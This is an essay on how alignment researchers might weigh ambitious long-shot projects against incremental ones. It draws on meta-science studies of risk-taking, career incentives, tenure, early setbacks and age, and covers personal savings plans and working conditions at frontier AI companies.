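The largest attempt to compare actual research with an efficient search comes from biomedicine. *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015) represented knowledge as a network of molecules, linking any two that appeared in the same document. According to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*, the data covered over 30,000 molecules and came from more than two million papers and almost 300,000 patents.

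The researchers described a search strategy with five parameters, such as how strongly scientists prefer well-connected molecules. The science writer Philip Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that they measured a strategy's efficiency by how many experiments it needed to find a given share of the links now known. They then tested thousands of strategies on a supercomputer.

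As fields matured, actual research became more cautious and concentrated on central, well-studied molecules, while the efficient strategies tried more distant connections. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) adds that publishing more failed experiments would also speed up discovery. In a companion study, scientists were six times more likely to repeat a known link than to report a new one, a ratio that held steady for 25 years.

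*The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) found similar crowding in drug development. In its simulation, current practice led to 1,121 proteins being targeted, with as many as 175 drugs for a single protein. A broader search led to 4,055 being targeted, with at most ten drugs per protein. But testing more targets is useful only if enough of them lead to working drugs.

These studies are evidence about which way biomedicine should move, but they don't give an ideal share of risky projects that another field could copy. Two outside experts quoted in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015) raised further doubts. Daniele Fanelli pointed out that the study was observational, so scientists may have had good scientific reasons to be cautious. John Ioannidis thought that step-by-step progress and synthesis may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation. The measure of efficiency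 also counts every link equally, but a few results may account for most of the value of alignment research.

The finding supports long shots in alignment less than it first seems to. Rzhetsky said that concentrating on a small part of the network works for new fields, where many experiments have a good chance of revealing something. Alignment is a young field, and much of its incremental work may still be at that stage. The case for more risk is stronger in the parts of alignment where many people already make small changes to the same few methods.

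### What alignment researchers work on now

Hardly anyone disputes that alignment needs both ambitious and incremental work. This helps someone choose a project only if they know how much of each already exists, and the available counts are poor.

Arb Research's figure of more than 500 staff covers only company teams that adjust trained models, and no comparable headcount seems to exist for ambitious work. Arb Research also labels many agendas as designed for an average, pessimistic or worst case. Adjusting trained models and monitoring written reasoning are labeled "average", while reverse-engineering and protocols for containing an untrusted model are labeled "worst-case". These labels are a poor substitute for a count of long shots, because the worst-case group includes containment protocols, which are an existing method. Arb Research also acknowledges that its review mostly captures work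 that is already easy to write papers about, so it probably misses some early, unusual projects.

The best funding figure comes from a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large philanthropic funder, who replied to Braun's post in 2026. The grantmaker could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year to researchers using mathematical methods to seek higher assurance of safety. That was more than the funder had spent on its two flagship calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024, though it had not yet paid out all the money. It wanted to spend more on ambitious work.

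These figures allow only a rough estimate of ambitious work's share of the field. If a year of one researcher's work costs $200,000 to $400,000 in total (an invented range), $40 million pays for 100 to 200 years of work. Spread over one to three years, that would support 33 to 200 people at a time. Combined with Arb Research's figure of 500 company staff, they would make up 6% to 29% of the total. This estimate leaves out ambitious work inside companies, such as Gao's, and counts some mathematical work that may be incremental. It also treats all 500 company staff as alignment researchers. If most of them are mainly making products more useful, ambitious work already has a much larger share.

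### The dispute over the right proportions

Christiano leads ARC, which is looking for a fundamentally new method, but he thinks the large majority of alignment work should be scientific understanding, with "a bit of effort" on the most promising routes to such methods. He also thinks the safety community undervalues work like ARC's. The two views are compatible if new methods now get less than even that small share, or if too little of the effort goes to the best ideas.

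Braun wants a larger change because he guesses that the gap in expected value between ambitious and incremental work is wider than his critics believe. His main critic in the thread could not name any ambitious direction that deserved stronger encouragement, and thought readers of LessWrong, the forum where much alignment research appears, were "overall too enthusiastic and credulous" about new ones. The critic was glad that ARC had tried its approach, but thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall because the people working on it could have done something more useful.

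So Christiano and the critic both approve of ARC, and disagree more about how many other bets people should work on. Going by the group calculation, the critic could be right about interpretability in two ways. Its chance of success may have been below the break-even point from the start, or it may have been a good bet for the first few people and then attracted too many. The second possibility wouldn't count against a new long shot that almost nobody is working on.

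Another commenter argued that researchers who try to be more ambitious often do worse work because they ignore interesting directions that they do not yet know how to scale up. If so, urging everyone to aim higher could lead to more ambitious projects but make each one less likely to succeed.

Kitcher's formula can show which beliefs imply that a small share of researchers should look for new methods, and which imply a large share. The table gives this share for a field of 1,000 researchers, assuming that existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down (the middle of Christiano's range) and that new methods matter only if they do. The share then depends on how likely it is that enough research would find a replacement, and on how quickly extra people help, measured by how much of an approach's potential the first 100 people achieve.

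| Achieved by the first 100 people | 5% chance that a replacement can be found | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| 26% | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 39% | 9% | 23% | 32% |
| 63% | 30% | 36% | 41% |

People who agree with Christiano about the risk of a breakdown could therefore defend any share from nothing to about two-fifths. The choice depends largely on how soon existing methods become crowded, which people debating ambition rarely mention. The model also undervalues existing methods by assuming they are worth nothing after a breakdown, even though they could still give researchers time to find a replacement.

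The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* stresses that moving scientists from one method to another is hard in practice, which makes training and recruitment important. An engineer who is good at adjusting large models may have little to offer ARC, so the mix will change mostly through what new people choose to learn.

A newcomer can choose a project without knowing what share of the field should ideally work on long shots. She can find out how many people are working on a particular long shot, ask them which assumptions they share, and estimate what she would add. If five people are already pursuing an idea and all rely on the same untested claim, a sixth may contribute most by testing that claim or starting from a different one.

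## Seeing how publication and hiring reward safe projects

A newcomer who has found a neglected long shot also has to consider how later employers would see a failure. Academic careers depend largely on published results, and a CV seldom mentions a risky project that failed. An employer who sees a two-year gap can't tell whether the applicant tried something ambitious or did very little. Kevin Gross, a statistician, and Carl Bergstrom, an evolutionary biologist, built the model in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* around this ambiguity.

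### A model of hidden risk and effort

Each researcher in the model carries out one study and chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the study's risk, r, the chance that it yields nothing publishable even if the researcher works as hard as possible. Riskier studies produce more valuable results on average when they succeed. The second is effort, e. More effort makes a good result more likely, but it also places a burden on the researcher, c(e), which rises faster and faster as effort increases.

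The scientific community sees only the value of the result, v, which is zero if the study fails. It gives the researcher a reward, w(v), which covers pay, jobs and prestige. The researcher's payoff is

payoff = average of u(w(v)) − c(e)

where u is the utility of the reward to a risk-averse researcher.

Scientists set these rewards themselves, for example when a hiring committee decides how much a paper in a leading journal should count. In the model, they choose the rewards that give researchers the highest payoff, but the total cannot exceed what the public will pay for the results.

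If researchers received the same reward whatever they produced, they would have no reason to work, so the community has to reward publications more than failures. But researchers can also earn a publication by choosing a safe study, so rewarding publications discourages risk. The community could offset this by rewarding major results far more than minor ones, but researchers' livelihoods would then depend heavily on luck. Researchers therefore settle for more equal rewards and safer science.

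In Gross and Bergstrom's example of this, the chance of a publication is e × (1 − r) and the average value of a published result is r. The average value of a study is then e × r × (1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 when r is 0.5 and e is 1. The example also assumes that the cost of effort is 0.1 × e², that utility is the square root of the reward, and that the public pays exactly what the results are worth.

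| Arrangement | Risk | Effort | Average value of a study | Researcher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The community can see risk and effort | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Risk and effort are hidden, and researchers set the rewards | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.203 | 0.34 |
| Risk and effort are hidden, and a planner sets the rewards | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The paper states most of these figures. Solving its equations gives the rest, namely the risk and effort researchers choose when they set the rewards, and the payoffs of 0.34 and 0.26.

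When the community can see what researchers do, it can require the best combination of risk and effort and give everyone a reward of 0.25, even those whose studies fail, because anyone who met the requirement and still failed was unlucky. When risk and effort are hidden, researchers choose rewards that lead to safer studies and slightly less work, and science loses about a fifth of its output.

The planner is an imaginary authority that puts scientific progress first and researchers' welfare second. Solving the equations again gives a planner's reward of 3.10 for a result worth 2 and 0.03 for a failure, while researchers would choose 1.58 and 0.07. The planner's rewards restore the lost output but leave researchers worse off, so a self-governing community would not adopt them. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that scientists' frustration with their own caution may be unavoidable and is not necessarily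 a sign of badly designed institutions.

The result depends mainly on effort being hidden. If the community could see effort but not risk, it could still reward everyone equally, and nobody would have a reason to avoid risky studies. Colleagues and supervisors often see how hard someone works. Gross and Bergstrom reply that university supervisors mostly reward researchers according to their reputation in the wider field, which can't see their effort. Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, notes that scientists might take more risks if they billed their hours as lawyers do, though Bergstrom told him he didn't want anyone counting his own hours.

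Gross and Bergstrom also assume in their model that all researchers are identical and that each carries out a single study. Real researchers differ in ability and in their willingness to take risks, and they can do safer work alongside a long shot. The proof that risk-taking falls covers only the case where effort changes the chance of publication but not the value of a published result. Risk-taking also fell in an example where effort changed both, but Gross and Bergstrom could not rule out exceptions.

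### What biomedical chemists gained from new combinations

Whether these pressures matter in practice depends on how large the reward is when a risky project succeeds. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) estimated this for biomedical chemistry, using the links between chemicals in about 6.5 million abstracts.

This was the companion to Rzhetsky and colleagues' study, in which repeats of known links outnumbered new links by six to one. Between 1983 and 2008, 12.4% of the links joined two known chemicals for the first time and 1.8% involved a new chemical. Those shares hardly changed, although the number of unexplored links rose from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones. But many of the unexplored links must have been physically impossible or pointless to study.

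Foster and colleagues then sorted whole papers by their most novel link and counted each paper's citations in its first three years. They used these counts to calculate how often each kind of project would have to produce a paper to earn as many citations on average as a conservative project.

| Kind of paper | Average citations | Chance of a paper needed to match a conservative project, relative to that project's chance |
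|---|---|---|
| Only known links | 8.38 | 100% |
| At least one new link, but no new chemical | 11.00 | 76% |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 65% |

For instance, if 90% of conservative projects yield a paper, at least 69% of projects seeking a new link would have to yield one, and at least 58% of those seeking a new chemical. Foster and colleagues had no data on projects that produced no paper, but they thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed so often, and concluded that the extra citations do not make up for the risk. The version published in 2015 reached the same conclusion, according to UChicago Medicine.

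Novel papers tend to gain recognition slowly, so by counting citations over only three years, Foster and colleagues may have underestimated how much the risky papers were eventually cited. But later citations don't help a researcher who needs a job within three years.

Foster and colleagues think the hope of exceptional recognition is the most likely reason scientists take more risks than citations alone would justify. They examined more than 241,000 papers by winners of 137 prizes and found that the winners had introduced new chemicals more often than other scientists. This does not show that taking risks to win a prize is a good bet, because the comparison does not measure how many scientists took similar risks and never won anything.

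### Competition between laboratories

O'Connor found in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* that fierce competition for posts can favour risk-takers, though it might be expected to make researchers more cautious. She simulated 100 laboratories, each either conservative or risky, which earned credit for successful projects. In every round, an old laboratory closed and a student from a successful one opened a new laboratory of the same type. The simulated researchers did not respond to incentives, so any change in the mix of laboratories came from whose students found posts.

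A conservative laboratory earned one unit of credit for each success and succeeded 80% of the time, so it averaged 0.8 units per round. In one set of simulations, a risky laboratory earned five units for each success, but its chance of success was fixed at random between zero and 18%, with low values more common. These settings imply that risky laboratories averaged about 0.25 units per round and that nearly a third never succeeded. The best averaged 0.9, slightly more than a conservative laboratory.

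In O'Connor's model, the laboratory with the most credit in a randomly drawn group trained the next laboratory head. Larger groups made competition stiffer, and risky laboratories took over more often because only the very top performers trained successors, and most of those performers were risk-takers.

A similar effect can make gambling sensible for a job applicant. Suppose 100 applicants all have the incremental project from the two-project example, and employers choose at random among those with equally good results. With two jobs available, each applicant has a 2% chance of getting one. An applicant who switches to the long shot has a 5% chance, because a successful long shot would beat every other applicant's result. With ten jobs, the incremental project gives a 10% chance and is the better choice. Bergstrom told Musser that he used to advise graduate students to play safe, until one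 replied that the odds of getting a job were now so poor that it made sense to gamble aggressively.

In the simulation, how well risky laboratories do depends on whether they can pass on their success. O'Connor points out that a student of an economist who models household bargaining can build more such models, but a student of Einstein probably can't repeat his achievements. When she gave the students of risk-takers a new random chance of success, they did no better on average than other risk-takers, and conservative laboratories tended to win. As success became easier to inherit, risky laboratories won more often.

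O'Connor presents the model as one way such a trend could arise and doesn't claim that it caused the caution seen in real fields. The model leaves out the pressure on young scientists to publish quickly on their own, which could favor conservative work even when competition is fierce.

Ambitious alignment research may also be hard to teach. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth writes that he has tried to train people to work on the hardest problems and now thinks nothing can replace years of technical study. By contrast, someone who has learned to apply a sparse autoencoder to one model can fairly easily teach a student to apply it to another.

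### Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob

Wentworth explains the field's preference for easier problems with a story about two new computer science graduates, Alice and Bob. Each joins a training programme such as MATS or AI Safety Camp, or gets a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge a question that would otherwise be too difficult. He produces small results on toy problems, feels he is making progress, and stays. Funders keep supporting him because they can see his results but can hardly measure whether they make a catastrophe less likely.

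If this happens to many newcomers, the field could shift toward easier problems even if no one changes their mind about which problems matter. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. After six months, 5 of those on the hard problem and 40 of those on the easy one have something to show, and everyone else leaves. The hard problem's share of the remaining 45 people is 11%, down from 50%.

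If the same rates apply in the next six months, the share falls to under 2%. But the five who made progress may be unusually well suited to the hard problem. If they now have an 80% chance of further progress, the share stays at 11%. The process would then have selected the right people, but the field would still have very few of them.

Wentworth's story gives a different cause for caution than Gross and Bergstrom's model, in which equally able researchers choose safe studies because of how the community will reward them. Alice chooses a hard problem, and she may work harder than Bob and convince everyone of it. Even with a guaranteed salary, she would have little reason to stay, because she doesn't know what to try next. Gross and Bergstrom also assume that the community values published results correctly, whereas Wentworth thinks funders overvalue Bob's. His story is closer to O'Connor's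 simulation, in which a way of working spreads because the people who use it keep their places.

One way to test these explanations would be to give newcomers who work on hard problems secure pay for several years. If fear of an unexplained failure is the main obstacle, many more should persist. If Wentworth is right, most would still leave or change subject, and the field would do better to recruit people with different skills.

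### Objections to the story

One researcher who commented on the essay thought Wentworth was far too confident about his examples. The known theoretical objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge do not rule out either approach, so Bob's work may be useful and Alice may have given up at the first obstacle. If so, impatience causes the problem, and even a capable person might need encouragement to continue.

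A reviewer wrote that Wentworth was wrong about several checkable facts, including the technical background of MATS participants, but gave no figures. The reviewer also noted that the field grows every year, including many agent foundations approaches. This growth is evidence against a strong form of the selection story, in which hard theoretical work should disappear. A weaker form could still be true if easier work has grown faster.

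Another commenter doubted that newcomers turn away from a difficulty as soon as they notice it, because alignment researchers gain approval for pointing out important new difficulties. Wentworth could plausibly reply that pointing out a difficulty takes much less time than working on it, and that approval does not provide an income.

Publication incentives would also work against Wentworth's remedy of recruiting people with the skills of a physics postdoc. Musser describes a study of 26 million papers in which just over 7% of papers by scientists established in a discipline reached the top 5% by citations, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the difficulty of learning a new subject, because the gap was equally large for young and old scientists. A physicist who moves into alignment may therefore look less successful for some time, even to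 a fair committee. Wentworth wants such recruits to form a largely separate community, which might protect them from the comparison but would make it harder for others to check their work.

### What alignment programmes and employers reward

Nobody seems to have published figures on how alignment employers treat applicants whose ambitious projects failed, or on how many people stop working on hard problems after a training programme. The available evidence is mostly testimony.

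In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, one researcher wrote that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to grind out papers for longer than they should. The researcher's first good paper was valuable because it showed they could do safety research and made later applications easier. They were much happier after they stopped chasing papers, and would have stopped earlier if short grants had not required visible progress. Another participant left alignment partly because funders wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas. This participant also thought slower, self-directed work suited some people better than MATS.

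Both accounts match the story of Alice and Bob. But they come from people who chose to comment on an essay making the same complaint, so they can't show how common the experience is. The first account suggests that the pressure may be strongest before a researcher has published anything, and that a single solid paper could relieve much of it.

Conferences differ in what they reward. Wentworth found ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, encouraging because he met many people there who were making progress on hard problems and were not being pushed out of the field. One of its organisers shared some of his concerns but objected to his blanket dismissal of other work. The organiser called sparse autoencoders exciting and research on debate vitally important. A specialised conference can give theorists an audience without requiring them to dismiss everyone else's research.

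Machine-learning researchers have also overlooked ambitious work because it seemed too simple. Gao recalled that for a long time many of them looked down on simply making language models larger, because the idea was not novel. An early paper showing how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed. A taste for novelty can reward long shots, but it can also discourage those that apply a familiar method at an ambitious scale.

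Online forums may have the opposite bias to hiring committees. One commenter on alignment research warned that the field has few agreed measures of quality, so people can gain status by announcing new research directions, inventing terminology and using impressive mathematics that supports no useful claim. Braun's critic similarly complained that LessWrong readers are too credulous about new directions. A newcomer could win praise online for an ambitious proposal and then find that employers want evidence of completed work.

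AI tools could change how much employers can learn from a publication record. Musser reports on a study of 41 million papers in which researchers who used AI tools published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, and advanced faster in their careers. AI use also favoured established topics over new ones. The tools may not have caused the difference in output and career progress, since productive people may be quicker to adopt them. But as safe, publishable results become easier to produce, a long list of them becomes weaker evidence of effort or skill. Committees that keep counting papers would then favour safe work even more, while those that read a candidate's best paper closely would have less reason to penalise a short list.

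## Choosing a career stage for a long shot

A failed long shot harms a newcomer more than it harms someone whose work employers already know. Senior researchers usually have better judgement about projects, a reputation that can survive one failure, and savings. They usually also have students or staff whose careers depend on their results, higher living costs, and fewer years in which to recover. A reputation can also hold people back. The essay *On the Process of Becoming a Great Scientist* argues that an unknown scientist has little to lose by promoting a radical idea, while older scientists become confined to the role of expert and people challenge their views less.

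### The price of waiting

Suppose a researcher plans to spend five years on each project in the two-project example and only has to choose which to do first. If she starts with the incremental project, the experience may improve her odds on the long shot. But powerful AI may arrive in those five years, or AI systems may do the long-shot work before she gets to it. The table shows the combined expected value of both projects, using invented figures. The long shot has a 5% chance of success if she starts with it.

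| Yearly chance that the second project becomes useless | Long shot first | Incremental first, long shot still at 5% | Incremental first, long shot rises to 7% | Incremental first, long shot rises to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 5.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

At a yearly chance of 10%, waiting is worthwhile only if five years of experience raise her odds from 5% to at least 6.8%. At 20%, her odds have to more than double. A short apprenticeship requires a much smaller improvement. At a yearly chance of 10%, one year of small projects is worthwhile if it raises her odds from 5% to 5.6%, even if the projects produce nothing else of value.

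### What professors do once their jobs are safe

American universities give professors a permanent post, called tenure, after several years of probation. One argument for tenure is that secure people will take more risks. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines for five years before and five years after they received tenure.

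Publication rates rose steeply during probation and usually peaked just before tenure. After tenure, they stayed high in laboratory sciences and fell in fields such as mathematics and economics. Papers gradually became more likely to combine earlier work in unusual ways, a measure of novelty, with no obvious jump at tenure. The share of papers among the 5% most cited in their subfield and year fell.

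About two-thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic after tenure, and about a third dropped one. Almost all also kept working on an earlier topic. After tenure, papers on new topics were more likely to be highly cited than papers on old ones. The old topics may therefore have been running out of good problems, which would explain part of the fall in highly cited work.

Tripodi and colleagues found that professors in the tenure system tended to publish their most-cited paper before tenure, when the pressure to impress was greatest. This complicates Sinatra and colleagues' finding that a physicist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come at any point in a career. In comparison groups outside the tenure system, Tripodi and colleagues also found that the timing was random.

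The study does not prove that tenure causes people to take risks. It also includes only professors who passed probation, so it leaves out the cases most relevant to a junior researcher, those of people who tried a long shot, failed and lost their post.

### How people recover from an early setback

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied what happens to junior scientists after they narrowly miss a grant. The grant was the R01 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth $1.3 million over five years on average. The paper compared 623 applicants who scored just below the funding line with 561 who scored just above it. Before the decision, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on ten measures, including publications and citations.

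Over the next ten years, both groups published about the same number of papers per person. In the first five years, 16.1% of papers by scientists who had narrowly missed were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. These figures cover only scientists who remained active in the NIH system by applying for or receiving further grants. A near miss led to a 12.6% chance of leaving that system permanently.

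Survivorship could create such an advantage without anyone improving, because the average rises when weaker scientists leave. A rough calculation suggests a limit to this effect. Suppose the near-miss group would have matched the winners' 13.3%, all its members would have published equally many papers, and the 12.6% who left would have written no highly cited ones. The rate among those who stayed would then be 13.3 ÷ 0.874, or 15.2%, which is still below 16.1%.

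In a tougher test, the researchers removed winners from the comparison until both groups had lost the same share of people. They removed the winners with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall. The near-miss group still did better, so the researchers concluded that survivorship may explain some of the advantage but not all. They could not explain the rest. More novel research, better-placed collaborators, changes of direction and moves to other institutions did not account for it.

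Someone deciding whether to risk a setback cannot assume she will be among those who stay, though some of those who left the NIH system may have found other funders or good jobs elsewhere. A near miss is also a mild failure. These applicants lost one application, and reviewers had rated their records almost high enough for a large grant. An alignment researcher whose two-year project collapses may have nothing comparable to show. The study is good evidence that one rejection need not ruin a career, but only weak evidence about the effects of losing several years' work.

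### Age and new ideas

Young scientists seem quicker to use new ideas. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2015), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, dated the words and short phrases in the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers published since 1946, then checked who had used the popular ones early. Younger researchers tended to use them sooner, except for the very newest researchers, according to Nature News' *Young scientists lead the way on fresh ideas* (2015). The most innovative pairing was an early-career first author, who usually does most of the work, with a mid-career last author, who usually supervises. The method identifies early users of new ideas, who may not have invented them.

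A much larger study by Haochuan Cui and colleagues covered 12.5 million scientists. In *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, Steimer (2026) reported that younger scientists wrote more "disruptive" papers, which later researchers cite without also citing the older work behind them. Older scientists more often connected existing ideas that nobody had linked before. The average age of the work scientists cited rose by about a month for each year of their careers. Lingfei Wu, one of the study's senior authors, told Pittwire (2026) that he now recommends 20-year-old papers to his students.

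There are good reasons to distrust the disruption measure. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with only three relevant citations can get a high score. If two later papers cite it without its sources and one cites both, it scores (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. In Cui's data, the countries with the highest share of disruptive papers were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), far ahead of China (26.9%). Larrègue and Gingras conclude that the index measures citation habits. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) retested the result with several related measures, which also fell as scientists aged, but it also expresses doubt that the index identifies work that overturns a field.

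Even on this measure, decline is not the same for everyone. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) examined 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. Those who kept moving into new fields were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as specialists were at the start of theirs. They also published fewer papers each year throughout their careers, which an employer who counts papers would hold against them.

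The best age to attempt a long shot may depend on the kind of work. Weinberg and Galenson divided Nobel laureates in economics into conceptual innovators, who reason from abstract principles, and experimental ones, who build up knowledge from experience. They found that 75% of the most conceptual laureates published their best work in the first ten years of their careers, while none of the experimental ones did. If alignment is similar, a new theory of agency would suit a newcomer better than a long shot that depends on years of practice with large models. But there are few laureates in economics, and the comparison leaves out young theorists whose big ideas failed.

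### Advice to newcomers

Several people discussing Braun's 2026 post thought newcomers should start small. One guessed that the median AI safety researcher is new to the field, and perhaps to research, and so should not be much more ambitious. Another observed that people with ambitious programmes tend to be less experienced, although good ambitious research is harder. Someone who finishes a small project every two months gets twelve results in two years and can compare each with what she expected. A long shot might give her one result in that time, or none. Braun agreed that narrow projects suit new researchers, but wanted them to remember that the work is narrow and why they chose it.

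The advice works only if the skills carry over. In another online exchange, a defender of empirical work compared alignment to a mountain that nobody has tried to climb, and argued that people can't tell from far away which part will be hardest, so they should build and test equipment first. A critic replied that most of this research isn't heading for the mountain. The critic wanted much more money to go to talented newcomers who attack the central problem independently, even at the expense of existing work. If the critic is right, a newcomer who spends two years on small projects learns to choose more projects like those.

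Teaching judgement directly has also proved difficult. Until at least 2024, the training programme MATS strongly emphasised research taste, the ability to recognise promising problems. Two commenters on Braun's post thought the results were disappointing, and one blamed the lack of a good way to tell whether people's taste had improved.

The argument against waiting is that people become more attached to their subject over time, and freeing them from their jobs costs more. The evidence on attachment is mixed. Pittwire reported that scientists' favourite reference typically dates from two years before their first paper. Yet most of the professors in the tenure study added a new topic in mid-career, so early habits did not prevent them from exploring. A newcomer who expects to return to a hard problem later could keep working on it a little each week in the meantime.

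The time needed to save for a long shot depends more on a researcher's spending than on her pay. A hypothetical researcher who takes home $72,000 a year and spends $48,000 must work for two years to save for one year without income. If her income later rises to $192,000 and her spending to $144,000, she will need three years. If she still spends $48,000, she will need only four months. Higher pay can be a real temptation. Braun guessed that Steven Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety research at an AI company. When Braun praised risk-takers, another participant replied that kind words don't pay the rent.

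Byrnes began working on alignment as a hobby and found funding later, so he could explore the subject before he needed to earn a living from it. Christiano returned to ARC after publishing research for more than a decade, so he can publicly give the programme a 10% chance without readers doubting his ability. Employers might doubt a newcomer who gave the same estimate in a job application.

### A junior plan and a senior plan

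The amounts in the two plans below are invented and after tax. Each plan allows six months to find a new job if the long shot fails.

| | Junior researcher | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Normal monthly pay | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| Monthly spending | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Before the main attempt | 24 months in an incremental job, with one day a week on the long shot | Saves while working full-time |
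| Main attempt | 6 months full-time, without pay | 24 months at half time and half pay |
| Savings needed | $48,000 (12 months' spending) | $168,000 (14 months' spending) |
| Total time on the long shot | 10.8 months | 12 months |
| Skills that remain saleable | Training and testing models; writing reliable research code | Judging proposals; managing research; current experimental skills |

The junior researcher saves $2,000 a month, so she has the full $48,000 after two years. By then she should also have at least one finished result, which would reassure an employer if the next six months produce nothing. She stops when half her savings are gone, because the other half has to cover her job search. Her day a week on the idea also adds up to nearly five months of work before she gives up her salary, and she may find a fatal flaw in that time.

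She should choose a long shot that uses some of the same skills as her job. Suppose she chooses pure mathematics instead, and expects her programming to get rusty and a job search to take nine months. She would then need $60,000, which would take her another six months of work to save.

The senior researcher keeps her post, but half pay leaves her $4,000 short each month. Over two years that comes to $96,000, and six months without any pay would cost another $72,000. If she has no savings, she would need three and a half years to save this much at her current spending. If she cut her spending to $8,000 a month, she would have no shortfall on half pay and would need only $48,000, which she could save in six months.

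Her staff are harder to protect. If she moves all of them to the long shot, a junior colleague could lose two years of publications to a risk that the senior researcher chose and could recover from more easily. She could keep most of the team on incremental projects and invite one junior colleague to join her part-time, which is close to the pairing that did best in Packalen and Bhattacharya's data. She should also run some of the experiments herself. Her reputation will probably survive a failure, but the field's tools change every few months, and two years of only supervising could leave her unable to do the technical work a new employer wants.

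## Weighing a post at an AI company

The incremental job in the junior researcher's plan could well be at a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable models. High pay would let her save what she needs sooner, and her salary would not depend on whether her project works. But the company would influence which projects she can try. Bilal Chughtai listed the arguments on both sides in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (2025), shortly before he joined a company's safety team. He thought that most people would struggle to pursue their own highly exploratory ideas there, and that anyone who isn't senior should expect to spend most of their time speeding up an existing agenda.

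### How a company influences the choice of project

Release schedules are one influence on research at an AI company. Anthropic's IPO filing described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). If releases set the research agenda, long projects would stop before each launch while their staff tested the new model, and some would never restart. Four launches a year, at three weeks each, would take up 23% of a researcher's time.

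Products also have to be cheap to run. Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a monitor that made Gemini, Google's main model, twice as expensive to run would double what Google spends on running it. Cost pressure favours simple tools, such as the probes that beat sparse autoencoders in his team's comparison. A researcher would notice this pressure if colleagues asked what a method would cost in production before anyone knew whether it worked.

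Safety researchers also compete for computing power. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic describes its supply as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, and demand has historically exceeded supply. If safety has low priority, its experiments will wait whenever customers need more or a large training run begins. Wang and Soni reported that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. One week can't show a trend, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the safety teams had asked for. This competition affects theorists less, because a project such as ARC's work on tiny networks needs little computing power.

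AI companies can give staff access to their newest models before release. Chughtai thinks this helps most with testing for dangerous abilities and building demonstrations of misbehaviour. If access decides what people study, a researcher would see colleagues drop questions they could answer with a small model each time a new large one arrived. Two commenters on Chughtai's post disagreed about how much the companies' other resources help. One, who works at such a company, said it was often most productive to avoid the in-house software. The other replied that staff have enough computing power to run more small experiments as well as larger ones, whereas some teams at Microsoft had shared the equivalent of about two older graphics processors.

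Pay could favour incremental projects if managers mainly promote people whose methods reach a product. In that case, recent promotions would have followed launches, and nobody would have been promoted after spending two years on an idea that failed. No company seems to have published figures on this. Chughtai believes that company teams judge safety work more by whether it improves safety than by whether it yields conference papers, which would suit a long shot that produces few papers. But staff often receive part of their pay as shares over several years, and at some companies they can rarely sell them. The shares give them a reason to stay and may make it harder for them to think objectively about the company's risks.

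### Limits on publication

A company may have good reasons to keep a safety result private, since publishing it could help rivals build more capable models or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. A researcher at a company with strict publication review would wait months to publish, and her papers would then lack the details other people need to build on them. These restrictions do more harm when the project is a long shot. If it fails and the company doesn't publish the result, outsiders learn nothing from it, and the researcher has a gap in her record that employers find hard to interpret.

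Chughtai wrote that publishing papers and releasing code is difficult at these companies, and a commenter added that companies sometimes forbid it. By Chughtai's account, in early 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team generally did not discuss unpublished research or work with outsiders, while Anthropic's alignment science team and Google DeepMind's interpretability team collaborated more widely.

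*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. It cites press reports that Google DeepMind might be holding research back for competitive reasons. However, Google DeepMind had also taken over the Gemini product, which could have reduced its output without any change in its rules on publishing. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke adds that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind say they have more trouble than others getting resources or permission to publish. This is second-hand, and he does not say how many people told him so.

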